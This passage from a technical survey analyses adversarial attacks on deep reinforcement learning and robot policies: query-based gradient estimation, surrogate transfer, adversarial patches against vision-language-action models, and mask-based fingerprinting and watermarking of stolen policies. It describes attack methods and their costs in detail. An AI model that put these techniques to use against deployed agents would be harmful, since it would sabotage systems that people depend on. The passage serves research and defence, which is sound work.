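where eᵢ stands for a change to pixel i alone. In the two-input policy with Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂, four queries give the exact gradient of Q₂ − Q₁, which is (−2, +1). On a curved function the estimate has an error that shrinks with δ².

Xiao and colleagues applied this method to policies. It needs two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for one 84 by 84 frame. The attacker must also see the policy's score for each action, because changing one pixel almost never changes which action scores highest.

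Large gradients tend to cluster in a few regions of an image, so the attacker can save queries by searching for those regions:

1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate the gradient at each.
2. Keep the pixels where its size is at least a threshold θ.
3. Estimate the gradient at their neighbours, and repeat from step 2.

This finds more of the important pixels than random sampling does if a sensitive pixel's neighbours are more likely to be sensitive than randomly chosen pixels. In TORCS, ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per frame and 100 rounds took about 6,000. Attacks using the sampled estimates lowered the return about as much as attacks using the full ones.

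Both versions are too slow to use on every frame. At 15 decisions a second, even 1,230 queries per frame would mean more than 18,000 queries a second. A fixed mask avoids this problem because the attacker estimates gradients for a few early frames and then stops querying. The full method needs 28,224 queries for a mask based on two of the first ten frames, as in some of the Pong tests, and about 450,000 for one based on 32 of 160 frames, as in Enduro.

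### Training a network on feedback

An attacker can also query the policy in advance to train a network that turns any clean state into a perturbed one. The attacker can then use this network during the attack without querying the policy again.

Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack that doesn't need the policy's weights. The attack, advRL-GAN, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. It compresses the state into a short list of features and adds a learned perturbation to them, and the generator turns the result back into an image. The attack's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Three further terms in the loss push the agent towards its least preferred action, keep the features within their usual range, and keep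 the image close to the original.

The attack trained for 800,000 steps. Each step uses the policy twice, once to find its least preferred action in the clean state and once to see how it reacts to the altered one, so training takes about 1.6 million queries. These are average returns over ten trials for A3C agents. The transferred perturbations come from a surrogate with a different network design:

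| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best transferred attack | The same attack with the policy's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 345.8 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −12.1 | 19.5 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,767 | 1,890 | 250 |

The advantage over transfer is large only in Pong. Ten trials are too few to conclude much from the other two differences. The published table also contains at least one error, since it lists a Pong score of −22 for another attack when the lowest possible score is −21.

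The Pong result also depends on the attacker knowing the agent's least preferred action. Without the term for that action in the loss, the agent scored 32.6 points higher, which means the attack had no effect. A system that reveals only the action it takes would not give the attacker this information.

*SEBA* needs only the chosen action and the reward, and it works on simulated robots that act from camera images. It trains a generator using a "shadow" critic, which estimates the return that the agent will collect under attack. The attacker can't send gradients through the agent, so it sends them through the critic to train the generator to produce perturbations that lower the estimated return. Training alternates between the generator and the critic, with one held fixed while the other learns.

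This attack resembles the one that minimises V(s + η), which often failed because a low estimate for an observation doesn't make the agent act badly. Here, however, the shadow critic learns from attacked episodes, so its estimates reflect what the agent did after seeing each perturbed image. When the critic learned from clean images instead, the return under attack in Walker Walk was 118 rather than 36.

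SEBA also trains a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward, and uses it to simulate part of the experience. This cuts the number of steps in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000 and leaves the attack about equally strong. The policy still has to answer 800,000 queries, because the attacker needs its action for every simulated image as well. The table compares average returns at ε = 8/255 with those under SimBA, an attack that tries out small changes by querying the policy, and PGD, which uses the weights:

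| Task | No attack | SEBA | SimBA | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 1.6 | 52 | 151 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 36 | 69 | 343 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 17 | 33 | 118 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 232 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

SimBA needs no training but makes 400 queries at every step, so two 1,000-step episodes would take as many queries as SEBA's whole training. The learned adversaries, PA-AD and SA-RL, needed about four million queries each in the same tests.

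The weights can still be useful to an attacker, even though SEBA outperformed PGD. PGD accounts only for the current step, while SEBA's critic also accounts for later ones. PA-AD, which uses the weights and also accounts for later steps, did more damage than SEBA to Rainbow agents in Atari games. It lowered the Pong score to −21, compared with 3 under SEBA.

### Transfer between policies for the same game

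An attacker who can't query the policy, or who fears that queries will reveal the attack, can train a surrogate. Huang and colleagues tested this approach with the one-step attacks from their 2017 study. They computed each perturbation on one policy and applied it to another, for every pairing of their best policies. The two policies differed only in their random initialization in one test and were trained with different algorithms in the other.

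The attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed on the target policy itself did the most damage, those computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less, and those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did the least. Even the different-algorithm perturbations lowered the return considerably in most games, especially at larger ε. All the policies had the same network design, however, so the test did not measure transfer between designs.

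In most cases, the L1 attack, which changes a few pixels a lot, lost almost none of its effect when transferred between policies trained with different algorithms. One likely reason is that it can draw a fake version of something all the policies learned to react to, such as the ball in Pong. A faint pattern spread over the whole frame probably depends more on the details of one network.

An attacker who can query the policy can build a stronger attack by training a surrogate to imitate it than by training one independently. Xiao and colleagues recorded the target policy's Q-values and trained a surrogate to reproduce them. In the driving simulator TORCS, perturbations computed on this surrogate did more damage than those computed on independently trained surrogates.

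### Surrogates trained only by watching

Training a surrogate by reinforcement learning requires access to the environment, which the owner of a real system may not give. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can only eavesdrop on the agent. The attacker always sees the states and may also see the rewards or the actions. What it sees determines what a surrogate can learn:

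| The attacker sees | The surrogate predicts | Effect of its perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States only | the next frame | usually weakest, but close to the best in Breakout |
| States and rewards | the return to expect | needs a larger ε |
| States and actions | the agent's action | similar to a surrogate trained in the environment |

The tests covered DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games, with ten episodes for each setting. The result for the next-frame surrogate is the most surprising, because this network receives no information about actions or scores. To predict the next frame, however, it must track moving objects, including those the agent relies on. In Breakout, the current frame and the agent's move fully determine the next frame, so predicting the frame amounts to predicting the move.

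Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, reported much less favourable results for a similar attack. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a network to predict the agent's actions, which it did with 86% accuracy in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the transferred perturbations changed the agent's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. But they did not lower the return significantly more than noise did in any of the three games.

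The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they attacked differently trained agents. Inkawhich and colleagues had also found that small random noise badly hurt ordinary agents, so they trained the agents for their main tests with noise added, which ruled out noise as the explanation for the damage their attacks did. Zhao and colleagues attacked ordinary agents, and if noise alone can ruin an agent, a better-aimed perturbation can do little more damage.

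Agents for the same game also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Zhao and colleagues' Pong agents failed at a perturbation length of 0.8, and noise harmed them about as much as the attacks did. That length corresponds to an ε of just under 0.01 over a whole frame, and Tekgul and Marchal's Pong agent withstood noise at that level. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret without a noise control on the same agent, and this applies to the early experiments too.

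### Robot policies trained by imitation

The most complete recent table of transfer results comes from *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, whose robot-arm policies learned from human demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning. The study covers five training methods:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) maps images straight to actions.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images.
- IBC scores possible actions and searches for the best one.
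- The diffusion policy starts from random actions and refines them in steps.
- VQ-BET uses a transformer to choose from a learned set of movements.

For each method, the attacker built a fixed mask with ε = 0.0625, or 16 of 256 grey levels, and added it to the camera images of other policies. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the task Can (moving a drink can to a bin), then in Square (fitting a square nut onto a rod). Source and victim policies were trained separately even when they used the same method. The table omits IBC as a victim because it almost never completed either task even without an attack.

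| Source of the mask | BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion | VQ-BET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 72 / 64 | 83 / 41 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 68 |
| BC | 2 / 7 | 48 / 4 | 31 / 93 | 91 / 47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 24 / 47 | 48 / 0 | 61 / 89 | 83 / 41 |
| IBC | 47 / 63 | 57 / 1 | 88 / 90 | 84 / 41 |
| Diffusion | 1 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 50 / 22 |
| VQ-BET | 46 / 43 | 52 / 1 | 50 / 87 | 30 / 10 |

Transfer is far from symmetric. In Square, the diffusion policy's mask reduced BC to 4%, but BC's mask left the diffusion policy at 93%. Similarity between the two policies can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The source policy seems to matter at least as much. Masks from the diffusion policy were the most effective, or tied for most effective, against every victim except VQ-BET. In Can, they did more harm to LSTM-GMM than a mask from another LSTM-GMM policy did.

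Few masks transferred in the easier task, Lift. The largest reported relative drop was 88%, for an LSTM-GMM policy whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. But random noise alone lowered that policy's success rate to 41%, so the mask's pattern accounts for only part of the drop.

An attack's success can also depend heavily on the training run. On the Lift task, a mask built on a BC policy cut that policy's success rate to 7%, whereas masks built on separately trained BC policies left it at 77% on average. On the harder Can task, the figures were 0% and 2%, so it hardly mattered which run the mask came from.

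The same weakness exists in larger robot models called vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Developers also train most of these models on demonstrations. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on them that uses a patch, a visible picture covering a small part of the scene. The attacker trains a single patch on one model, varying its position and angle at random so that it works from different viewpoints, and then uses it on other models. The patch transferred between models and between tasks, in simulation and on physical robots.

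The method pushes the internal features that the surrogate extracts from an image as far as possible from their normal values, rather than targeting the surrogate's actions. To make the patch hard to counteract, it repeatedly computes a small perturbation that weakens the patch's effect, then improves the patch against that perturbation. This imitates a surrogate trained to resist attacks, without retraining a large model. Surrogates trained that way had produced more transferable attacks on image classifiers.

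### Why transfer varies

In a linear policy, the effect of a transferred perturbation depends on the angle φ between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the gradient of the target's Q-value difference has length g, a perturbation of length ℓ along the surrogate's gradient shifts that difference by

g · ℓ · cos φ.

With the target's own gradient, cos φ is 1. For random noise in a frame of 7,056 pixels, it is typically about 1/84. If the surrogate's gradient gives 0.2, the attacker needs a perturbation five times as long to get the same effect as with the weights, but that gradient is still about 17 times as effective as noise of the same length.

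This explains why transfer improves with the size of the perturbation. The transferred attacks that failed in Yu and Sun's Pong test had an ε of at most 0.003, less than one grey level. Perturbations that small were enough when the attack used the policy's own weights, but not when it used a surrogate whose gradient pointed in a partly different direction.

Inkawhich and colleagues propose, as a condition for transfer, that the gradients of the two networks' losses with respect to the input have a similar shape. Two networks can meet this condition if they rely on the same features, even for different tasks. Researchers have often attributed transfer to a stronger condition, similar decision boundaries, meaning that the networks switch from one answer to another at similar inputs. The snooping experiments count against this as a general explanation, since a network that predicts frames has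 no boundaries between actions.

Lu and colleagues measured how far robot models share features. A linear map from the surrogate's features to the target's explained about 65% of the variation. They also prove that if this map is A and the part it fails to explain changes by at most e, then

change in the target's features ≥ σ·(change in the surrogate's features) − e,

where σ is the smallest singular value of A, the factor by which the map stretches the direction it shrinks most. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Their measurements show that the best-matched directions agree almost perfectly, but σ depends on the worst-matched one. If the models share only some of their features, σ may be close to zero, and the bound then promises nothing. A successful patch probably works because it moves features along the shared directions.

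Reinforcement learning adds another source of difference between policies, because an agent's own actions determine which states it sees during training, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of images. A different random start can therefore lead to different experience and different learned features.

This may also limit attacks that fit the surrogate too closely. Inkawhich and colleagues expected an iterative attack with momentum to transfer better than a single gradient step, but it was less effective. They suggest that the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that the target lacks. Yu and Sun's results are mixed. In Breakout, with ε = 0.0003, ten steps of PGD on the surrogate reduced the target agent's score to 80, while a single step reduced it only to 142. In Chopper Command, with ε = 0.005, the single step was slightly more effective.

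### Features shared between games

Korkmaz tested whether perturbations transfer even between different games. The study defines a high-sensitivity direction as one along which a small shift greatly lowers the return, while a random shift of the same length, which serves as a control for noise, has almost no effect.

Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbation that changes the action in one randomly chosen state, mostly with the Carlini–Wagner method, and rescaled it to a fixed length. Korkmaz then added it to every state of another episode, which could come from the same game, a different game, or a policy trained with a different algorithm. The perturbation directions worked well across states of the same game and, in several cases, across games. Policies trained to resist attacks shared some of these directions with ordinary policies.

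A linear policy shows how a direction found in one state can work in others. Suppose each action a has the score wₐ · s in state s, where wₐ contains one weight per pixel. Adding w_b to any state raises the score of action b by |w_b|². If the weights of the other actions overlap little with w_b, their scores rise much less, so adding a large enough multiple of w_b makes the policy choose b in every state. Korkmaz found real examples in which one direction pushed a policy towards the same action in many states.

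Korkmaz's explanation is that the games contain "non-robust features", patterns that help the agent choose actions but that tiny changes can alter. On this view, the weakness comes from the training environments and not from any one network. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same finding as evidence that policies learn an approximately linear structure. Another possibility is that Atari policies share sensitive directions because they process images in similar ways. Varying the network design and the games separately would help distinguish these explanations.

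### Why a chosen action transfers less readily

Most of these transfer tests counted an attack as successful if it reduced the return at all or made the policy fail its task. Forcing another policy to take a particular action is harder, because both policies must be sensitive to the same pixels and the perturbation must push both toward the same action.

An attack computed on a surrogate can transfer to the target policy as an untargeted attack but fail as a targeted one. Suppose both policies take a single input x and choose action A when x is below 0.1. Above 0.1, the surrogate chooses B, while the target policy chooses C up to 0.3 and B beyond that. At x = 0, an attacker who wants B computes a shift of 0.2 on the surrogate. The same shift changes the target policy's action, but to C instead of B.

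A transferred attack is less likely to produce the specific action the attacker wants when the policy has more actions to choose from. Suppose a transferred mask changes the target policy's action at 60% of steps in a game with six actions. If each of the other five actions is equally likely to result, the attacker gets the one it wants at only 12% of steps. The attack could still make the agent lose the game, but it is far too unreliable to control the agent.

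Zhao and colleagues point out that a surrogate trained on recordings of a good agent has examples only of the actions that agent prefers. It therefore has little basis for predicting what would make the agent take an action it normally avoids, or which of those actions would do the most harm. As the attack leads the agent into states missing from the recordings, the surrogate's predictions get worse, and in their tests the attack weakened as it went on.

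Querying the target policy avoids much of this difficulty because the attacker can observe how that policy responds. *SEBA* succeeded in pushing one component of a robot's action into a chosen tenth of its range at 91% to 99% of steps, depending on the task.

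## Can a mask be selected to work on one policy only?

The owner of a policy may want a mask that makes the policy and every copy of it take the same odd actions, while other policies do something else. If a competitor's agent also takes those actions under the mask, that is evidence that the competitor copied the policy. Researchers call this fingerprinting. FLARE, which Tekgul and Asokan built to fingerprint policies, selects its masks partly for their failure to transfer to other policies, whereas an attacker who lacks the policy's weights wants a perturbation that transfers.

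The idea comes from image classifiers. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a search for perturbed images that mislead a classifier and its modified copies but not independently trained classifiers. To check a suspect, the owner submits these images one by one. Submitting unrelated frames to an agent in the middle of a game would interrupt its task, but a verifier can add a mask to what the agent already sees. FLARE then compares the suspect's actions with those of the owner's policy, not with a list of labels.

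### Building the candidates

The owner needs several independently trained policies for the same game. FLARE looks for a mask δ that maximises, over recorded states s,

L₀(s + δ) − averageᵢ [mᵢ(s) · Lᵢ(s + δ)].

L₀ is the cross-entropy loss of the owner's policy for the action it takes in s without the mask, and Lᵢ is the same quantity for independent policy i. The switch mᵢ(s) is 1 if the two policies take the same action in the clean state, and 0 otherwise.

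The first term of the loss pushes the owner's policy off its usual action, and the second keeps the other policies on theirs. If the owner's policy and another policy both normally go up, and the mask changes only the owner's action, their actions must differ. But if the owner's policy normally goes up and the other goes down, the second term is switched off. A mask that makes both fire then achieves a very low loss, even though the two policies now take the same action. A low loss therefore can't guarantee that a mask is specific to one policy, so the selection step has to reject the masks that aren't.

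To make a candidate mask, the owner records one episode, picks 100 of its states at random, averages the gradient of the loss over them and takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, much like OSFW(U). Drawing another 100 states gives another candidate. The mask can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05, or about 13 of 255 grey levels. That is five times the size at which fixed masks ruined the performance of DQN agents in Pong and Freeway.

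### One dissenting policy is enough

FLARE tests each candidate on one further episode. If F is the fooling rate on the owner's policy and Aᵢ is its action agreement with independent policy i under the mask, the non-transferability score is

F · maxᵢ (1 − Aᵢ).

FLARE accepts the mask if F is at least 0.8 and the score is at least 0.7. It stops when it has ten masks, or after 1,000 trials.

Because of the maximum, only the policy that agrees least with the owner's counts. Take a mask with a fooling rate of 0.9 and agreements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 with three independent policies:

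| Disagreement used | Score | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest (FLARE) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | yes |
| Average | 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48 | no |
| Smallest | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | no |

FLARE accepts this mask even though two of the three independent policies match the owner's policy at more than half the steps, which would count as a sign of theft under FLARE's own verification rule.

The maximum seems intentional, because Tekgul and Asokan repeat it in their conference slides and the paper derives from it the requirement that the lowest agreement be under 0.125. That threshold is correct only when the fooling rate is exactly 0.8. A mask that fools the owner's policy at every step passes with a lowest agreement of 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 expected if two policies choose at random among the four actions in these tests.

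The rule also gets easier to satisfy as the owner adds independent policies, although more policies should make the check stricter. Suppose a mask has a 30% chance of disagreeing strongly with each policy, independently of the others. It passes 30% of the time if the owner has one such policy and 83% of the time with five. If the mask had to disagree strongly with all five, it would pass only 0.24% of the time, and the owner would need about 4,100 candidates to fill a list of ten.

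The strictest rule may not be usable either. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with image classifiers. Its method, AnaFP, uses a pool of other models to estimate how far each perturbed image may lie from the decision boundary. The estimate can be based on the worst model in the pool or on a less extreme quantile. The paper measures the probability that a random stolen copy matches more fingerprints than a random independent model, where 0.5 is chance. Close to the worst case, no image qualified. At the median, 56 images qualified and this probability reached 0.957. The laxest setting produced 1,158 fingerprints, but the probability fell to 0.896. FLARE could make a similar compromise by using the median agreement, which would give the mask in the example a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

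How much FLARE's selection filters out varies a lot between policies. The numbers of trials needed for ten masks were:

| | A2C | DQN | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 34 | 46 | 14 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 110 | 38 | 10 |

For PPO in Ms. Pac-Man, every candidate passed. Tekgul and Asokan attribute the 110 trials for A2C to high agreement with some of the independent policies. This can't be the full explanation under the published formula, because high agreement with some policies doesn't block a mask if at least one other independent policy disagrees.

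### From ten masks to a verdict

The verifier is a trusted third party who can query the suspect but not inspect it. For each mask, the verifier:

1. starts a new episode and adds the mask to 40 consecutive states from a random point onwards;
2. gives the same masked states to the owner's policy;
3. counts the mask as a vote for "stolen" if the two policies take the same action in at least half of the states.

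The suspect counts as a copy if more than half of the masks indicate that it is one, which means at least six of ten. The procedure needs 400 masked states. Keeping the window short limits the damage to the agent's play. In Pong, verification lowered the agent's return by 1–2% of the gap between its normal return and the worst possible one, and in Ms. Pac-Man by 18–28%.

The vote is necessary because single masks aren't reliable. Tekgul and Asokan found that one or two masks occasionally reached an agreement of 0.5 or more with an independent policy, even though that policy behaved differently in the clean states. This is to be expected, since the selection rule lets a mask match four policies if it misses the fifth.

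If each mask had a 20% chance of matching an unrelated policy, and these matches were independent, six or more of the ten would match only 0.6% of the time. But the masks share the same recorded episode, owner's policy and comparison policies, so, as with random restarts, many of them may exploit the same weakness. If an unrelated policy also has that weakness, those masks will all wrongly match it.

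### Exact copies, altered copies and strangers

Tekgul and Asokan tested FLARE on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained one owner's policy with each of A2C, DQN and PPO, and five independent policies for each owner's policy, for a total of six owner's policies and thirty independent ones.

Agreement with exact copies was close to 1.0 in most cases. This provides little information about the masks, because identical networks compute the same output from the same input, whatever the mask.

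The results for independent policies are more informative. Average agreement was always below 0.5, and the vote produced no false accusations. However, the five policies trained with the owner's algorithm had already been used in the loss and in the selection, so only the ten trained with other algorithms were held out. Perturbations usually transfer better between policies trained with the same algorithm, so a false accusation is most likely for a new policy trained with the owner's algorithm, which the experiment did not test. Even for the other algorithms, 60 comparisons without an error are consistent with a false accusation rate of about 5%, and the comparisons overlap because each independent policy appears in more than one.

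A thief would probably alter the copy. Tekgul and Asokan fine-tuned the copies for up to 200 more episodes at a hundredth of the learning rate. In a second test they pruned the network, meaning that they removed a share of its weakest connections, and then fine-tuned it for 200 episodes. Return lost is again the share of the gap between normal and worst possible play:

| Policy | Fine-tuned: agreement (votes) | Return lost | Half pruned: agreement (votes) | Return lost |
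| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, A2C | 0.94 (10) | 0 | 0.91 (9) | 0 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.90 (9) | 0 | 0.66 (7) | 0.80 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.88 (9) | 0 | 0.67 (7) | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.62 (6) | 0 | 0.65 (7) | 0.03 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 0.16 (2) | 0.87 | 0.00 (0) | 0.74 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 0.25 (3) | 0.51 | 0.33 (3) | 0.57 |

In Pong, the masks identified every altered copy that still played well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they failed to identify the altered DQN and PPO copies, but Tekgul and Asokan don't count these as failures because the alterations had reduced the copies' performance by at least 40% of the return gap. This is reasonable because a thief gains little from a ruined agent. However, the study has no altered copy of these two policies that still plays well, so we don't know whether FLARE would identify one. The Ms. Pac-Man PPO copy was right at the 40% threshold after 100 episodes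 of fine-tuning, with a loss of 0.40, and agreement had fallen to 0.11.

The A2C copy in Ms. Pac-Man is the most worrying result. It lost no return, but the votes against it fell from nine after 50 episodes of training to eight after 100 and six after 200. It would have escaped detection with one fewer vote, so a thief might be able to avoid being caught by training the copy for longer.

### Why full-size masks survive changes to the policy

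FLARE's loss doesn't include modified copies of the policy, so it doesn't optimize the masks to survive fine-tuning. Tekgul and Asokan attribute the masks' survival to their size. They compared FLARE's masks with those from the minimum-distance method behind UAP-S.

A full-size mask can still work after fine-tuning that defeats a minimum-distance mask. For example, the two-input policy with Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂ takes action 1 at (0.5, 0.8). The full-size mask (−0.1, +0.1) puts Q₂ ahead by 0.1, while a minimum-distance mask that goes 5% past the boundary, (−0.084, +0.042), puts it ahead by only 0.01. Suppose fine-tuning a copy of the policy changes Q₁ slightly, to 2.05x₁. The copy still takes action 1 without a mask. Q₂ still wins with the full-size mask, by 0.9 to 0.82, but it loses with the minimum-distance mask, by 0.842 to 0.853, so that mask no longer works as a fingerprint for the copy.

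Here is how often the owner's policy and a copy fine-tuned for 200 episodes took the same action, counting only states in which the mask had misled the owner's policy:

| Policy | Same clean action: minimum-distance | Same clean action: FLARE | Different clean actions: minimum-distance | Different clean actions: FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, A2C | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
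| Pong, PPO | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

For the DQN agent in Pong, the minimum-distance masks almost stopped working as fingerprints, while FLARE's masks forced the same wrong action on the owner's policy and the copy, even where fine-tuning had changed the copy's normal action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the two kinds of mask performed much more similarly.

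Size may not be the only cause. A minimum-distance search may push different states towards different actions, whereas Tekgul and Asokan describe FLARE as pushing states towards one common action. Scaling the minimum-distance masks up to the full bound would distinguish these explanations, but they didn't try it.

Yang and colleagues do something close to this for classifiers. AnaFP finds the shortest perturbation δ* that changes the label of an image and multiplies it by a stretch factor τ, with

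1 + 2e / (c‖δ*‖) < τ < m / (2K‖δ*‖).

On the left, e is the most that a thief's modifications shift the network's outputs, and c is how steeply the owner's network changes at the boundary. The more a thief can shift the outputs, the further past the boundary the fingerprint has to lie. On the right, m is the margin by which independent models score the original label above the others, and K is how fast their outputs can change. If τ exceeds the upper limit, the label may change in independent models too. Sometimes the lower limit is above the upper one, in which case AnaFP discards the image. Choosing τ inside the interval worked better than setting it at either limit.

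FLARE has the same conflict between survival and specificity, but it uses a single value of ε for every policy, chosen by trying several. The range of usable values can be narrow. In Ms. Pac-Man, the minimum-distance search found no usable mask for the DQN agent at ε = 0.05, and with a larger bound the masks transferred to other policies and led to false accusations.

### Masks chosen without regard to transfer

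A dishonest owner could skip the selection on purpose. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023), accusers search for perturbed inputs that transfer to other models and present them as evidence against models that nobody stole. The attack worked against every tested scheme of the common type and against Amazon's image recognition service. A later scheme, *FIT-Print* (2025), uses targeted fingerprints to make such false claims harder.

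Tekgul and Asokan tried the same trick on FLARE. The accuser was the independent policy that played most like the owner's. It built masks without the second term of the loss and without the non-transferability check, so the test also gives some idea of what selection contributes. These are the results in Pong with FLARE's usual bound:

| Algorithm | Agreement with the falsely accused policy | Average agreement with other independent policies |
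| --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 0.45 (5 votes) | 0.32 (3 votes) |
| DQN | 0.37 (4 votes) | 0.01 (1 vote) |
| PPO | 0.56 (5 votes) | 0.56 (6 votes) |

Only the PPO masks transferred to other policies. The vote on the accused PPO policy was tied, just short of upholding the false claim, but on average the masks would have upheld such a claim against the other PPO policies. With ε = 0.2, eight of ten votes went against the accused policy. The false claims for A2C and DQN failed even though the masks had not been selected to work on one policy only. Selection may therefore matter mainly for PPO, where the rule in FLARE accepted almost every candidate mask.

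Larger masks didn't transfer better for A2C and DQN, which seems odd. Agreement with the accused A2C policy was 0.40 at ε = 0.5, slightly less than at 0.05. A mask that large hides much of the screen and would probably disrupt any policy, but two disrupted policies need not choose the same action. The spread of the A2C results supports this explanation. At ε = 0.05 the standard deviation was 0.47, close to the maximum possible for numbers between 0 and 1, so most masks must have produced either almost complete agreement or almost none. This would be expected if a mask makes each policy repeat a single action and the two actions sometimes match.

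FLARE's non-transferability score measures whether two policies take the same action under the mask, so an independent policy that loses every game by taking other wrong actions still counts as a success. Tekgul and Asokan don't report the return of independent policies under the masks. Their results support the claim that a mask can cause an action specific to one policy, but not that it harms only that policy. An attacker who wanted to sabotage one agent and spare the rest would have to select masks by measuring the fooling rate or return of the other agents.

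To defend against false claims, Tekgul and Asokan suggest that the verifier limit the size of the masks and train more independent policies for comparison. The size limit doesn't help with PPO in Pong, where the masks already carried over to other policies at FLARE's own limit. And in their version the verifier rejects the claim if the masks match all of the independent policies, so here too a bad mask would be accepted if it failed to match just one of them.

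### What removes the fingerprint

A thief who knows about FLARE could make the copy act at random some of the time, but this lowered the copy's return before it changed FLARE's verdict. Using Visual Foresight did not help either. This defence predicts the next frame from earlier ones and acts on the prediction when the real frame looks manipulated, but the earlier frames also carry the mask, so the prediction can lead to the same wrong action.

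Adversarial training removed the fingerprint. Tekgul and Asokan fine-tuned stolen DQN policies with RADIAL-DQN, a method that trains an agent to withstand small perturbations. In Pong, agreement fell to 0.04, none of the ten masks identified the copy as stolen, and the copy still won every game. Agreement can fall this far below chance because the mask still pushes the owner's policy off its usual action, while the hardened copy probably keeps taking that action.

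In Ms. Pac-Man, the best version of the hardened copy scored higher than the original, and FLARE still recognised it with six votes. The version at the end of training got only four votes and had lost 0.39 of the return gap. That loss is just inside Tekgul and Asokan's limit of 0.4, so this copy escaped by their definition, although they say that the thief can't escape in this game.

An owner can respond by hardening the policy and then computing the masks on the hardened version, but has to do this before the theft. A thief who repeated the training on this policy no longer escaped in Pong, where agreement was at least 0.84. In Ms. Pac-Man, the only version of the copy that escaped had lost 0.55.

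Results for classifiers are mixed. In the study of conferrable examples, adversarial training from scratch removed the fingerprint most effectively. AnaFP held up much better, scoring 0.983 on the measure where 0.5 is chance. Its test is also cleaner than FLARE's, with 120 altered copies and 120 independent models that played no part in building the fingerprints. AnaFP's score dropped to 0.756 when the thief used distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the stolen one.

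FLARE has no comparable result for policies copied by imitation. Tekgul and Asokan tried to make such copies but couldn't produce good ones, and left the question open. The question matters more now because *Stealthy Imitation* (2024) presents an attack that copies a policy through queries alone, without access to the environment.

### Later work plants a mark instead

The owner of a policy builds a watermark into it as a signal, whereas a fingerprint relies on weaknesses the policy already has. Several recent methods for robots use watermarks. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides a fixed message in a robot model's training images and later detects its trace by swapping in two specially trained modules. The detector's confidence was 100% for the marked model and 0.01% for an unmarked one.

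For comparison, they tried to recognise the same model by its response to adversarial inputs. The attack succeeded on 52% of attempts against the protected model, 76% against an unmarked model and 89% against a fine-tuned copy of the protected one. They conclude that such responses are not specific to one model. But they adapted an existing attack and didn't filter out perturbations that transfer to other models, so the result shows why a selection step is needed, but not whether FLARE's would work on these models. FLARE would also need a new definition of agreement for continuous actions, such as the distance between the suspect's action and the owner's.

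Other watermarks use the random numbers that a policy draws when it acts. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) shapes this noise so that an auditor can detect it in video of the moving robot. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides a secret key in the noise from which a robot model generates its movements. With 16 test runs, this method detected every marked model at a false alarm rate of 1%. The mark doesn't pass to a new policy trained to imitate the marked one. The method also assumes that the thief can't replace the component that draws the noise, but a thief with the weights could. FLARE assumes that the thief has the weights, and its masks depend only on the stolen network.

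## What does it show when an attack fails?

A successful attack proves that a policy has a weakness, but a failed one rules out only that attack, with those settings, on that policy. FLARE's masks stopped working on some stolen policies because adversarial training had changed how those policies react to small perturbations. An attack can also fail because the attacker built it badly, chose the wrong candidate or stopped searching too early, and the agent's score looks the same in either case.

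### A hardened agent in Pong

In the 2020 paper that introduced the MAD attack, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a widely used way to harden a policy. They model the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary may show the agent any state ŝ from an allowed set in place of the true state s. Training adds to the usual loss a penalty that grows with how much the worst allowed ŝ could change the agent's action.

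They justify the penalty with a bound on how much value the strongest adversary can take away in any state:

loss of value ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

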